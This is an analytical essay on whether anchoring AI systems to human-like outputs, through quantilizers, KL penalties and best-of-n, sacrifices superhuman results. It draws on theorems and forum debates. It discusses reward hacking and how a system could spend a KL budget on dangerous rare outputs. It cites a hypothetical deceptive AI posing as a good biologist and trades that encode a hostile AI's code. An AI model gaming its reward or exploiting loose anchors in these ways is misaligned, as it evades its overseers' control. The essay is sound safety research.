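# Whether Anchoring AI to Human-Like Outputs Also Gives Up Superhuman Results

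## The argument and the terms it uses

Anchoring, in AI safety, means keeping an AI system's outputs close to what a person would plausibly have produced. The argument for it is that people very rarely cause catastrophes, so a system that behaves much as people do should very rarely cause them either. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes the purest version, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such a system will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction.

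The objection to anchoring is that people also very rarely cure a disease or settle a famous conjecture. A system that stays close enough to human behaviour to be safe may therefore stay too close to be worth building.

### The human prior and its tail

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of human writing, until it assigns sensible probabilities to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying those probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. The resulting distribution over complete outputs is the human prior, which researchers also call the base distribution or the base policy. Because the prior comes from the model's predictions and isn't a record of past texts, an output that nobody has written can still have a fair amount of probability if it follows from patterns in what people have written.

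Suppose someone asks such a model for a treatment for a disease that no doctor can cure. Most of the probability goes to what people would write in reply, such as reviews of existing drugs, small variations on known compounds, apologies, and confident but wrong answers. Some possible replies describe a treatment that works, and the total probability of those replies is their prior mass. The average number of draws it takes to see one is one divided by the prior mass. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) base their account of language-model training on this quantity, which they call "response coverage". A set of outputs is in the tail when its prior mass is so small that it would take a great many draws to see a single member.

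Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured prior mass on a small scale in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, which asked for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy a certain equation. The model reached the right answer, 117, in about 3.9% of 128 attempts. Its makers had already tuned it to follow instructions, so its distribution is close to the human prior but not identical to it. They also checked how often several models would produce one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B did so 3.5% of the time, while Qwen3-8B, a newer and slightly larger model, never did in 10,000 samples. The outputs in the tail therefore depend on the model, and a better model does not necessarily give them more probability.

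### Anchors, best-of-n and verifiers

An anchor is any rule that limits how far a system's output distribution may move from the human prior. The crudest anchor bars any kind of output whose probability under the human prior falls below some level. A subtler one is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring outputs that together make up a set fraction of the human prior's probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers in a 2015 notice, *New paper*.

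The most widely used anchor is a penalty during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more probable. The penalty grows with the model's KL divergence from another model, called the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and is given here in units called nats. A KL budget is a cap on the total divergence over a whole task. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) wrote in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that all cutting-edge language models carry a penalty of this kind, with a purely predictive model as the reference.

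That is too sweeping as a description of current practice. Huang and colleagues discuss training methods, including some of DeepSeek's, that periodically reset the reference policy to a recent version of the model being trained. After enough resets, a model can end up far from the human prior even if it always stayed close to its current reference. A KL penalty therefore anchors a model to human behaviour only while the reference stays fixed.

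Best-of-n needs no further training. It draws n outputs, scores them, and keeps the best. Every candidate comes from the human prior, so the result is nearly always ordinary when n is small, but it can come from far out in the tail when n is large. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the method works if and only if the model gives good answers enough probability.

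A verifier accepts or rejects a finished output. It may be a proof checker, a test suite, another model, or a chemist with an assay. Verifiers matter because some tasks are far easier to check than to do, as Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A hard sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts. The filtered prior is the distribution left after discarding every output the verifier rejects and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Reward hacking is when a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted.

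### The argument in steps

With those terms in place the objection comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Superhuman solutions to a task have tiny prior mass.
2. An anchor depends on how probable outputs are under the human prior, and not on whether they are good.
3. Some catastrophic outputs also have tiny prior mass, and they score as well as the solutions do.
4. So an anchor strict enough to exclude those catastrophic outputs excludes the superhuman solutions too, and an anchor loose enough to admit the solutions admits the catastrophes.

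In an invented example, working treatments for the disease have a prior mass of one in a billion, and so do laboratory protocols that read just as well but would start an epidemic. A cut-off at one in a million removes both, while a cut-off at one in ten billion lets both through. Best-of-n has a similar effect. A thousand draws will almost certainly contain neither, but several billion will almost certainly contain both, and the one that scores higher is then selected.

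The second premise needs a slight qualification, because anchored systems usually have a score as well as an anchor and can favour one tail output over another. But if two outputs are equally improbable under the anchor, any preference between them has to come from the score.

Christiano's essay uses block stacking to show how little an action's probability under human behaviour has to do with its merit. A person stacking blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as a person does, but it takes ten seconds to stack them. Since the person never stacks that slowly, the robot minimises its KL divergence from the person by failing every time. Slow success is what everyone wants, and it isn't superhuman, but it has no prior mass, only because the robot and the person have different bodies.

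Huang and colleagues have a formal result that supports the same conclusion. To bring a model's average reward within a small gap of the best possible, the weight on a KL penalty to the original base model has to shrink in proportion to that gap. A firm, fixed anchor is therefore incompatible with large improvement, whatever the reward measures. The result does not show that the freedom a weaker penalty gives will lead to harm, which requires the third premise.

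### Jermyn's version

Adam Jermyn set out the dilemma in a forum post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He imagines prompting a large language model with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, followed by a description of how they plan to do it. A single sample from the model would be about as capable as a random good person. Such a model is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution.

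There are two obvious ways to get more out of the model, and Jermyn thinks both increase danger as well as capability. The first is to ask for an extremely capable good person. That may yield the best of human performance, but the model might then play a biologist whose wonderful invention also makes engineered pandemics easier. The second is to draw many samples and keep the best. The chosen sample may represent a biologist on the best day of their life, one more gifted than anyone now living, or a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. Jermyn also doubts that this sampling is worthwhile, because keeping the best of a thousand samples amounts to about ten bits of selection, and training a larger model for longer may achieve the same gain more efficiently.

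One commenter on the post objected that Jermyn should have compared a quantilizer with a system that has no model of human behaviour behind it, because a quantilizer is supposed to be safer than that, not safer than the bare generative model. The commenter added that quantilizers suit tasks that don't require very hard filtering, and was more concerned about whether the training distribution was safe to begin with than about the statistical trade-off. Another commenter suggested training the model on its own outputs so that "pretty good" biology gradually improves. Jermyn agreed that this seemed better than asking outright for a superhuman researcher, but thought a continuous path could well lead from a median human to a very dangerous model. The same concern applies to resetting the reference policy during training.

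Jermyn pairs world takeover with quantum chemistry. Both outcomes are unlikely under the human prior, but the argument works only if they are roughly equally unlikely, which does not follow. If solutions in quantum chemistry were a million times more probable than takeovers, a cut-off could easily separate the two.

### Doing what the overseer could not do

A related dispute arose on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on a post about the paper by Cohen and colleagues. One reader said that anchoring works until you want an AI to do something you could not do yourself. The reader thought that you then need a more direct account of what is good and bad.

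A commenter replied that rewards have the same problem. If a person can sensibly extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend their idea of normal behaviour to it too, and it is not obvious that imitation is more limited. The commenter added that normal behaviour is not necessarily safe. The first reader was unconvinced and argued that people can reasonably reward a won game of chess, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria, even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. This reader conceded that there are limits to how far anyone should extrapolate, but still saw a lot of room to reach "normal" ends by "abnormal" means.

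The objector seems right that people's judgements of outcomes can cover achievements that examples of their conduct cannot, since most people could recognise a cure for malaria and almost none could produce one. But an anchor is meant to prevent abnormal means, and a reward for the cure alone would be the same whether the plan relied on a clever new molecule or a secret trial on unwilling patients. A person who could not have devised the plan may not notice which of the two it contains.

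The defender of anchoring has a better answer than the one in the thread, which is that whether behaviour counts as human-like depends on how finely one describes it. Although no chemist has ever made the molecule that works, chemists make and test candidate molecules every day. Another commenter under the same post came close to this idea, proposing that outputs should look normal at every scale, from single tokens to a high-level summary. The commenter suspected that outputs which exploit a faulty reward would look strange in summary, while the ones people want would look more ordinary, but said this would have to be tested.

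Steven Byrnes presented a harsher version of the dilemma in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Random actions are astronomically unlikely to produce impressive feats, so something has to explain how a system achieves them. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. One is imitation of people, which carries over human decency but never gets far beyond human data. The other is a search for whatever actions bring about a desired result, which can go arbitrarily far and is ruthless by default.

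A commenter objected that people invent things, such as writing, so a very good imitator of people should invent things too. Byrnes replied that language models imitate what a person knows at a given moment, not how that person learns more. This claim is about how today's models learn and does not follow from the logic of imitation, and results from newer systems could overturn it.

### Rare texts and rare kinds of text

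One bad reply to the premise that superhuman solutions are improbable is that any long text is improbable. If a model gives each token in a 1,000-token text a probability of one in four, the whole text has a probability of about one in 10^602, whether it is a dull email or a proof of a great theorem.

Coin tosses illustrate the mistake. Suppose a coin with a 75% chance of heads is tossed sixteen times. The most probable single sequence is sixteen heads, at about 1%. Any particular sequence with twelve heads and four tails is about eighty times less probable. But there are 1,820 such sequences, and their combined probability is over 22%, which makes twelve the most probable number of heads.

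So the total prior probability of all successful outputs is what matters. The same proof can be written with its lemmas in a different order, in other notation, or with longer or shorter explanations. Each written version of the AIME solution is extremely improbable, but the model still solved the problem about once in 26 tries. Likewise, the danger in the third premise depends on the total prior probability of all catastrophic outputs, not the probability of any one of them.

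An output with little probability mass can also be within reach of training. Clay and colleagues trained the model on that AIME problem. When they rewarded only a correct final answer, its success rate rose to about 10% and stayed there. When they gave partial credit for five intermediate results, it rose to 92%. A complete solution can be rare even when each step is within reach once the previous one is in place. The researchers designed the partial credit by hand for this one problem. When they first suppressed the right answer until the model never gave it, partial credit improved the intermediate steps, but none of 128 final answers was correct.

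### Two meanings of "superhuman"

People use "superhuman" for outputs that humans would almost never produce, such as a proof that a whole field has failed to find. They also use it for ordinary outputs produced faster, more cheaply or with fewer mistakes than any person could manage. The argument applies only to the first kind.

A chess model can outplay the people it learned from while still choosing human-like moves. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000 and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of around 1500 with low-temperature sampling, which concentrates a model's choices on the moves it already considers most probable. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move they most commonly choose is often better than the one any single player would make. *Transcendence* proves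 that, in its setting, a model that imitates its sources without this adjustment never beats the best of them. Because the improvement comes from favouring moves that are already probable under the human prior, a cut-off on improbable moves would not have prevented it. The method has a limit, though, since a third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two more ways for an imitator to outdo its sources. The imitator can draw on the right specialist for each question, and it can combine what different specialists know, as a cryptographer and a lawyer might when working on a question that neither could answer alone. The combined answer may be one that no individual would have written, but a model that has learned both fields may still assign it a reasonable probability. Some results that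 look superhuman could therefore be well inside the human prior of a good enough model.

Ryan Carey is less hopeful. He writes in *When to use quantilization* that proposals that imitate human reasoning "basically can only make speed-superintelligence, rather than quality-superintelligence". Speed is still quite useful, since a thousand competent chemists working around the clock might find the treatment by ordinary means.

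The two meanings are harder to separate in long tasks. Suppose a strong player would choose the engine's move half the time, at every one of forty moves. No single move would be unusual, but the probability of the player matching the engine for the whole game is about one in a trillion. An anchor applied to each move separately would allow that game, while an anchor applied to complete games would rule it out. Harmful plans can also consist of ordinary steps, so the choice between anchoring steps and anchoring whole tasks affects both which superhuman results are lost and which harms are prevented.

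Whether the argument holds in practice depends on two empirical questions. The first is how rare useful outputs are compared with dangerous ones that score just as well. If working treatments outnumber disguised epidemics by a thousand to one, a random pick among the top scorers will be dangerous about once in a thousand times, and a cut-off may separate the two. If the ratio is reversed, searching the tail without help is too dangerous. The second question is whether a verifier can tell useful outputs from dangerous ones when both have already passed every test that went into the score.

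## What has been proved about anchors

Most theorems about anchors concern the ratio of an output's probability under the anchored system to its probability under the human prior. A quantilizer caps this ratio for every output. A KL budget limits only the average of the ratio's logarithm, so it protects much less well against rare catastrophes.

### The quantilizer's cap

A q-quantilizer ranks outputs by score, takes them from the top until their combined probability under the human prior reaches q, then samples from them in proportion to their prior probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the prior. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the best-scoring output that has nonzero probability under the prior.

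The chosen slice has a total probability of q under the human prior. The system scales that up to 1, so each output in the slice becomes 1/q times as probable as before, and outputs outside the slice get no probability. If an output straddles the edge of the slice, the system counts only part of its probability, so that output becomes less than 1/q times as probable. Therefore, no output or set of outputs becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the human prior.

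Jessica Taylor turned this into a guarantee about harms that nobody has thought to specify. Suppose each output does some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score ignores. However that harm is distributed among the outputs, a quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q does at most 1/q times as much harm on average as sampling from the prior. In MIRI's examples, choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm as the prior, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much.

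Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher average score. A rule that made one output more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if all the hidden cost fell on that output. Any rule that is safe against every possible cost must therefore keep every output within this cap. The best it can then do is raise the highest-scoring outputs to the cap until it runs out of probability, which is what a quantilizer does. A better anchor therefore requires some knowledge of which outputs are harmful.

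Quantilizers may be more practical than LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* suggests. The page describes quantilization as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* outlined how to build a quantilizer from a trusted language model. The method is to draw many samples, use a reward model to estimate the score that marks the top fraction q of outputs, and then keep sampling until an output beats that score. The drawback is that each accepted output takes about 1/q draws, or a million if q is one in a million.

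### Hidden benefits spoil the guarantee

Taylor's guarantee covers costs, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when it extends to a system's overall performance. He splits the value of an output into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. He assumes that the human demonstrations have an average implicit reward of at least −k.

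If no output can have an implicit reward above some ceiling c, then a quantilizer's average performance is at least its average explicit reward, minus k/q, minus (1/q − 1)c. No other kind of strategy can guarantee more. For example, if the explicit reward runs from 0 to 100, k is 1 and q is 0.1, performance could fall short of the explicit reward by up to 10 points with a ceiling of zero, and by up to 55 with a ceiling of 5. With a ceiling of zero and q at one in a million, the shortfall could reach a million points, so the guarantee is useless unless human-like outputs do almost no hidden harm.

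The guarantee depends on a limit to hidden benefits because these can mask hidden losses in the demonstrations. Suppose 1% of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another 1% has a hidden loss of 1,000. The two cancel, so the demonstrations look harmless on average. A one-in-ten quantilizer might keep every action in the harmful group and none in the beneficial group. One in ten of its outputs would then have the hidden loss, and its implicit reward would average −100. Larger hidden effects would lower that average without limit.

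Carey proves that if implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes either from pure imitation or from maximising the explicit reward, never from a quantilizer in between. MIRI reported Taylor's earlier finding that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

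The ceiling is needed to claim that a quantilizer's outputs will be good on balance, but not to claim that it will rarely start an epidemic, since the cap of 1/q applies to any set of outputs, whatever their value.

One natural alternative to a quantilizer has no guarantee. It adds a bonus for being human-like to each output's score, then chooses the single output with the highest total. Carey points out that when the range of possible actions is nearly continuous, each action has almost no probability under the demonstrations, so always choosing one of them can lead to an unlimited hidden loss. A quantilizer avoids this by choosing at random.

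### The trade-off between success and danger

Let u be the prior mass of the useful outputs for a task and d the prior mass of the dangerous ones. Under a quantilizer, the chance of a useful output is at most u/q and the chance of a dangerous one is at most d/q. The ratio of these limits is u/d, regardless of q. If both kinds of output score well enough to fall entirely inside the slice, the actual chances are u/q and d/q.

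Suppose working treatments for a disease have a prior probability of one in a million (u = 10^-6). The table gives the limits for three values of q, first with dangerous outputs a thousand times rarer than working treatments and then with both equally rare.

| q | Useful output, at most | Dangerous output, at most, if d = 10^-9 | Dangerous output, at most, if d = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
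| 10^-3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10^-6 | certain | 1 in 1,000 | certain |

With d at one in a billion, a quantilizer could be almost sure to find a treatment while having at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something dangerous. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the danger and on how often people use the system. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand independent uses would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous output. A developer who insists on a risk of at most one in a million per use has to set q at 10^-3, which leaves at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a treatment.

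More generally, a developer who will accept a danger of at most t must set q to at least d/t, so the probability of success is at most t × u/d. For success to be nearly certain at a danger of one in a million, useful outputs would have to be about a million times as common as dangerous ones. If the two are equally common, the chance of success cannot exceed the accepted danger. In that case, the setting that might find a treatment every time offers no protection, because the table's limit on its danger is "certain".

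Repeating attempts to make up for the low success rate raises the total danger. With q at 10^-3 and d at one in a billion, finding a treatment takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Each attempt carries a danger of one in a million, so the combined danger is about 1 in 1,000, the same as the looser quantilizer risked in a single attempt. Someone would also have to recognise the one treatment among 999 failures.

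These limits hold for a developer who does not know how dangerous outputs score. A small enough q removes all the dangerous outputs if treatments reliably outscore them, but if the dangerous outputs score highest, shrinking q eventually leaves only those. The score can therefore improve on u/d only to the extent that it already ranks good outputs above bad ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a more encouraging result for an agent that gets false rewards in a few "corrupt" states. For example, a house robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with high observed reward and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and rewards run from 0 to 1, it falls short of the best possible reward by only about 0.06 per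 step. But the proof assumes that at least 3% of states offer a reward of about 0.97 or more, which makes good states about thirty times as common as corrupt ones. Superhuman solutions are thought to be hard to find because far fewer than 3% of outputs contain one.

Their paper also explains why a developer has to be careful about what the system samples. The agent just described picks among states. If it instead picked among high-reward policies, meaning whole ways of behaving, most of them might be different routes to the same shower. Each extra route adds to the prior mass of the dangerous set, so a single flaw in the reward that can be exploited in many ways can make d large.

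### What a KL budget guarantees

A system's KL divergence from the human prior is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over the outputs the system produces, where π(y) is the probability of output y under the system and p(y) is its probability under the prior. As a formula, KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/p(y)).

Switching to the filtered prior of a verifier that accepts exactly the useful outputs makes a useful output certain. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other distribution whose outputs always pass the verifier is closer to the base model. If the base model gives a useful output with probability u, the switch makes every useful output 1/u times as likely. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore ln(1/u), or 13.8 nats when u is one in a million. Accepting 99% certainty lowers it only slightly, to about 13.6 nats.

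A developer who wants that treatment therefore has to allow a budget of about 13.8 nats. The budget limits how far the system moves but not in which direction, so a system could use all of it on the dangerous outputs. Raising the probability of a set of outputs from x to y uses at least y ln(y/x) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − x)) nats. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this formula to find the worst case for agents in an uncertain environment, and shows that any budget smaller than ln(1/x) corresponds to exactly one worst-case value of y.

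A limit of 13.8 nats prevents a system from making a dangerous one-in-a-billion event certain, which would take 20.7 nats, but it still lets the system raise the event's probability to about 70%. A quantilizer with q at one in a million is also 13.8 nats from the prior, but it caps the probability of the same event at 0.1%. So two systems can be equally far from human behaviour by this measure, while the worst-case probabilities their anchors allow differ by a factor of 700.

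The difference comes from the logarithm. In a comment under J Bostock's 2024 LessWrong post *To limit impact limit KL divergence*, a reader imagined a safe model with a one in a trillion chance of stabbing someone in the face. The penalty for stabbing someone would be only the logarithm of a trillion, or 27.6 nats. The reader proposed restricting the system to the most likely actions that together make up 98% of the safe model's probability. This is the same crude cut-off as before, and it would exclude most unheard-of treatments along with the bizarre acts.

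Bostock proposes running a powerful, untrusted model alongside a weaker, trusted one and blending their output probabilities so that the result stays within a KL budget of the trusted model. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that nothing that happens afterwards can increase the divergence. If the blended output probabilities are within one nat of the trusted model's, so are the probabilities of the outputs' effects on the world, and nobody has to predict what those effects will be.

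The protection is weak, as Bostock acknowledges. When the budget is small, the worst-case probability of catastrophe is roughly the budget divided by ln(1/x), where x is the trusted model's own probability of causing one, so it rises in proportion to the budget but hardly falls as the trusted model gets safer. With a budget of one nat and a trusted model that causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses, the worst case is about 6%. Making the trusted model a billion times safer would only reduce the worst case to just under 3%, whereas it would reduce a quantilizer's cap by a factor of a billion.

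*To limit impact limit KL divergence* adds that the benefits may grow more slowly than this danger, depending on how rewards are distributed. If scores follow a bell curve, for instance, raising the average score by s standard deviations requires a KL divergence of s²/2 nats. Doubling the improvement then requires four times the divergence, which also means about four times the worst-case danger when the divergence is small.

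Another standard inequality limits how much extra error an anchored system can make. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers a score whose error always lies in some range of width M. Moving away from the base model can then change the average error by at most M√(KL/2). This limit is useful at 0.02 nats, where it is a tenth of the range. But the average error can never change by more than M anyway, so the inequality is informative only below 2 nats, and the treatment requires 13.8.

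### What a KL-penalised system would do

All of this assumes a system that uses its budget in the worst possible way. Training a system to maximize reward minus a KL penalty does not particularly favor that behavior, and an exact formula describes what the system would do if training worked perfectly. Each output's probability would be its prior probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the shared target of several common training methods.

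The odds between any two outputs are therefore their original odds multiplied by e raised to the difference in their rewards divided by β, as *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, shows. If two outputs earn the same reward, their odds do not change. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this to reward hacking. When every accepted output earns the same reward, hacks make up exactly the same share of accepted outputs as they did in the reference policy, however weak the penalty.

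In the disease example, suppose treatments and dangerous outputs both earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. With u at one in a million and d at one in a billion, about one accepted output in 1,001 is dangerous, which is far below 70% and almost the same as the quantilizer's 0.1%. But if d equals u, half of the accepted outputs are dangerous. The ratio of dangerous outputs to treatments is d to u for the KL-penalised optimum, as it is for the quantilizer.

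The penalty does worse when dangerous outputs can score higher than useful ones. Producing treatments 99% of the time requires a penalty strength β of about 0.054. If a dangerous output scores 1.5 and a treatment scores 1, that setting raises the dangerous output's probability nearly 10,000 times more than the treatment's. Dangerous outputs start out only a thousand times rarer than treatments, so they would make up about 91% of all outputs. A quantilizer with q at one in a million would still limit them to 0.1%. A pass-or-fail reward also prevents the problem, because no output can score above a pass.

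Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied rewards with no upper limit. They found that if the reward's errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare very quickly, loosening the KL penalty makes the optimal system arbitrarily useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some systems get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. For example, if one of the base model's outputs in a billion has a mistaken reward of a million, a system can produce such outputs 1% of the time with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15 nats, and its average reward goes up by 10,000. The reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that this may not last, because many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed.

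Real training may also miss the optimum. Dymetman shows that as the penalty shrinks, the optimum approaches the filtered prior, which keeps the original odds among accepted outputs. Actual models cannot represent that distribution exactly, and he argues that they tend to concentrate on a few accepted outputs. He compares two imperfect candidates in a toy case with five outputs, three of them valid. The first is close to the filtered prior and gives valid outputs 93% of the time. The second gives valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single one. With a weak enough penalty, the second scores better on the objective. If a model collapses in this way, the ratio u/d no longer predicts how often it will be dangerous, because that depends almost entirely on which output it settles on.

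*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, proves that staying close to the reference policy limits how much the probability of a hack can change, whatever policy training produces. That probability is guaranteed to be small only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the KL divergence is also small. The penalty does not depend on which of the accepted answers are correct. This is a mathematical version of the second premise of the argument against anchoring.

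### Best-of-n has both kinds of limit

Best-of-n can only select an output that appears among its n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's prior probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q equal to 1/n, although it spreads its choices a little differently. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the factor by which best-of-n multiplies an output's probability as n·x^(n−1), where x is the output's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With a thousand draws, an output at the very top becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was under the prior, while one at the 99th percentile becomes less than a twentieth as likely. About 63% of the outputs best-of-n selects come from the top thousandth, compared with all of those a quantilizer selects.

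Beirami and colleagues proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had given as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives either a good answer or a bad one with equal probability. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is close to exact when the model almost never produces the same output twice, as is usual with long texts. It gives 5.9 nats for a thousand samples and 12.8 for a million.

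A limit of 12.8 nats on KL divergence would, on its own, allow the probability of a dangerous output to rise from one in a billion to about 65%. Best-of-a-million stays within that limit, but the cap holds the probability to 0.1%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) connects the KL limit to the cap by bounding best-of-n under a family of divergences, some of which put more weight than KL on the outputs whose probability has grown the most. As that weight increases, the bound approaches ln n, the logarithm of the cap. So best-of-n is comparatively safe because of the way it selects, and its KL divergence is a poor guide to how safe it is.

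### Bits of selection

Itai Bar-Natan made a more dismissive argument on LessWrong in 2021. He claimed that a quantilizer with q equal to 2^-n performs as well as a perfect optimiser limited to n bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by limiting how much it can output and had mostly decided that this was not good enough, so Bar-Natan concluded that quantilizers were a failure too.

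His proof goes in both directions. If random bits generate the strategies, the best strategy that n bits can describe makes up about 2^-n of them. A quantilizer that keeps only the top 2^-n, or slightly less, will therefore choose something at least as good. Conversely, if a pseudo-random generator produces a long numbered list of strategies, about one in every 2^n will be in the top 2^-n, so one of these will almost certainly appear within a few multiples of 2^n entries. Its number takes only about n bits to write down, so an optimiser with that much output can select the strategy by outputting its number.

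Setting q at one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits, or the 13.8 nats that the treatment required, which is not much information. Some decisions need even less. *To limit impact limit KL divergence* gives the example of a doctor choosing between two drugs, for whom one bit is enough.

A commenter replied that Bar-Natan's argument depends on the base distribution, and gave the example of a humanoid robot meant to make coffee. If the base distribution consists of random motor commands, nearly all of them leave the robot twitching on the floor, and only an absurdly small q would produce any coffee. But if people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantilizer that picks from the top quarter of an imitation of their attempts will do better than they do. In Bar-Natan's terms, a superintelligence is choosing two bits, but those bits only determine which human-like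 attempt the robot makes.

The reply seems right, and it leaves the equivalence intact. Selecting among human attempts can only produce something a person might plausibly do, whereas selecting among random programs can produce any short program, including a hostile one. This is very reassuring with two bits of selection, but with twenty the system is choosing among about a million human-like outputs, and whether it can find something terrible among them again depends on d. The comparison also assumes that the model of human behaviour is accurate, which is a separate problem.

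### Likely steps and unlikely plans

The cap of 1/q applies to a single choice by the quantilizer. If it chooses one step at a time, the caps multiply. A system that quantilizes two decisions at one in eight each can make a particular pair 64 times as likely. If it quantilized the pair as a single choice, the limit would be eight. A system that keeps the better half of the options at each of 20 steps can make a complete plan about a million times as likely, even though no step has more than doubled in probability.

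If the total harm from a plan is the sum of the harms from its steps, and the steps are independent, then quantilizing each step separately still keeps the total within 1/q times the harm the prior would have caused. This bound fails when the harm comes from the combination of steps. Taylor gives the example of a system that buys or sells one share every minute, where each choice is a coin toss under the base distribution. A computer elsewhere records every trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the resulting file as a program. The system could choose trades that spell out the source code of a hostile AI. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the probability of the whole sequence under that distribution is about one in 2^1,000,000.

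A limit on KL divergence behaves similarly, except that it adds up across tokens, whereas the caps multiply. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token comes to 21 nats over 2,100 tokens, which is enough to make a one-in-a-billion outcome certain if its rarity is spread evenly along the text. The same allowance gives some protection against an outcome that depends on one very unlikely token. If that token has a probability of one in a billion, 0.01 nats can raise it only to about one in 1,200. To prevent both kinds of disaster, a developer needs a limit on each step and a limit on the whole task.

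Bostock considered letting a system decide how to divide a fixed total among its tokens. The problem is that the system can detect when it has happened to produce an unlikely token and plan its use of the rest of the total accordingly. Bostock expects a system that uses up the total to fail gracefully, because it would continue as the trusted model.

Resetting the reference policy during training can let the divergence grow even faster. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on adapting robot-control models, works through a simple case in which the policy is a bell curve whose centre shifts by the same amount each round. The distance from the previous policy stays constant, while the distance from the original grows with the square of the number of rounds. If each round moves the policy 0.01 nats from the previous one, after 100 rounds it is 100 nats from the original,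 although the distances for each round add up to only 1 nat.

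## Models of what the tail contains

The limits on anchors depend heavily on u/d, the ratio of useful to dangerous prior mass, which is an input to the theorems. Whether rare, high-scoring outputs are mostly useful or mostly dangerous depends on the task, how the score can go wrong, and the probabilities a predictive model assigns to their possible sources.

### Score against hidden cost

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, draws a system's possible actions as a region on a graph. One axis shows an action's score on the measure the designers wrote down, and the other shows how far that score overstates the action's real value to them. In one drawing, most actions have modest scores that are only slightly overstated. A thinner part of the region has higher scores that are also only slightly overstated, and an even thinner part has the highest scores, which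 are enormously overstated. In another drawing, the middle part is missing, so the only high scores are greatly overstated ones.

Anchoring can work in the first situation if the developer picks the right strictness. Suppose the top thousandth of human-like outputs score well and do little harm, except for the top millionth of all outputs, which score even better but are ruinous. A quantilizer that samples from the top thousandth picks a ruinous output about once in 1,000 tries. If it samples from the top tenth, that falls to once in 100,000, but 99% of its outputs are mediocre. If it samples from the top millionth, every output is ruinous. The developer cannot see the harm, so they cannot tell from the scores where the good range ends.

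In the second situation, no setting of the anchor helps. A loose anchor allows harmful actions and a strict one gives ordinary results, so according to the post, the designers have chosen a terrible score. The argument against anchoring concerns a third situation, in which ruinous actions and actions that do little harm reach the same scores and are about equally rare.

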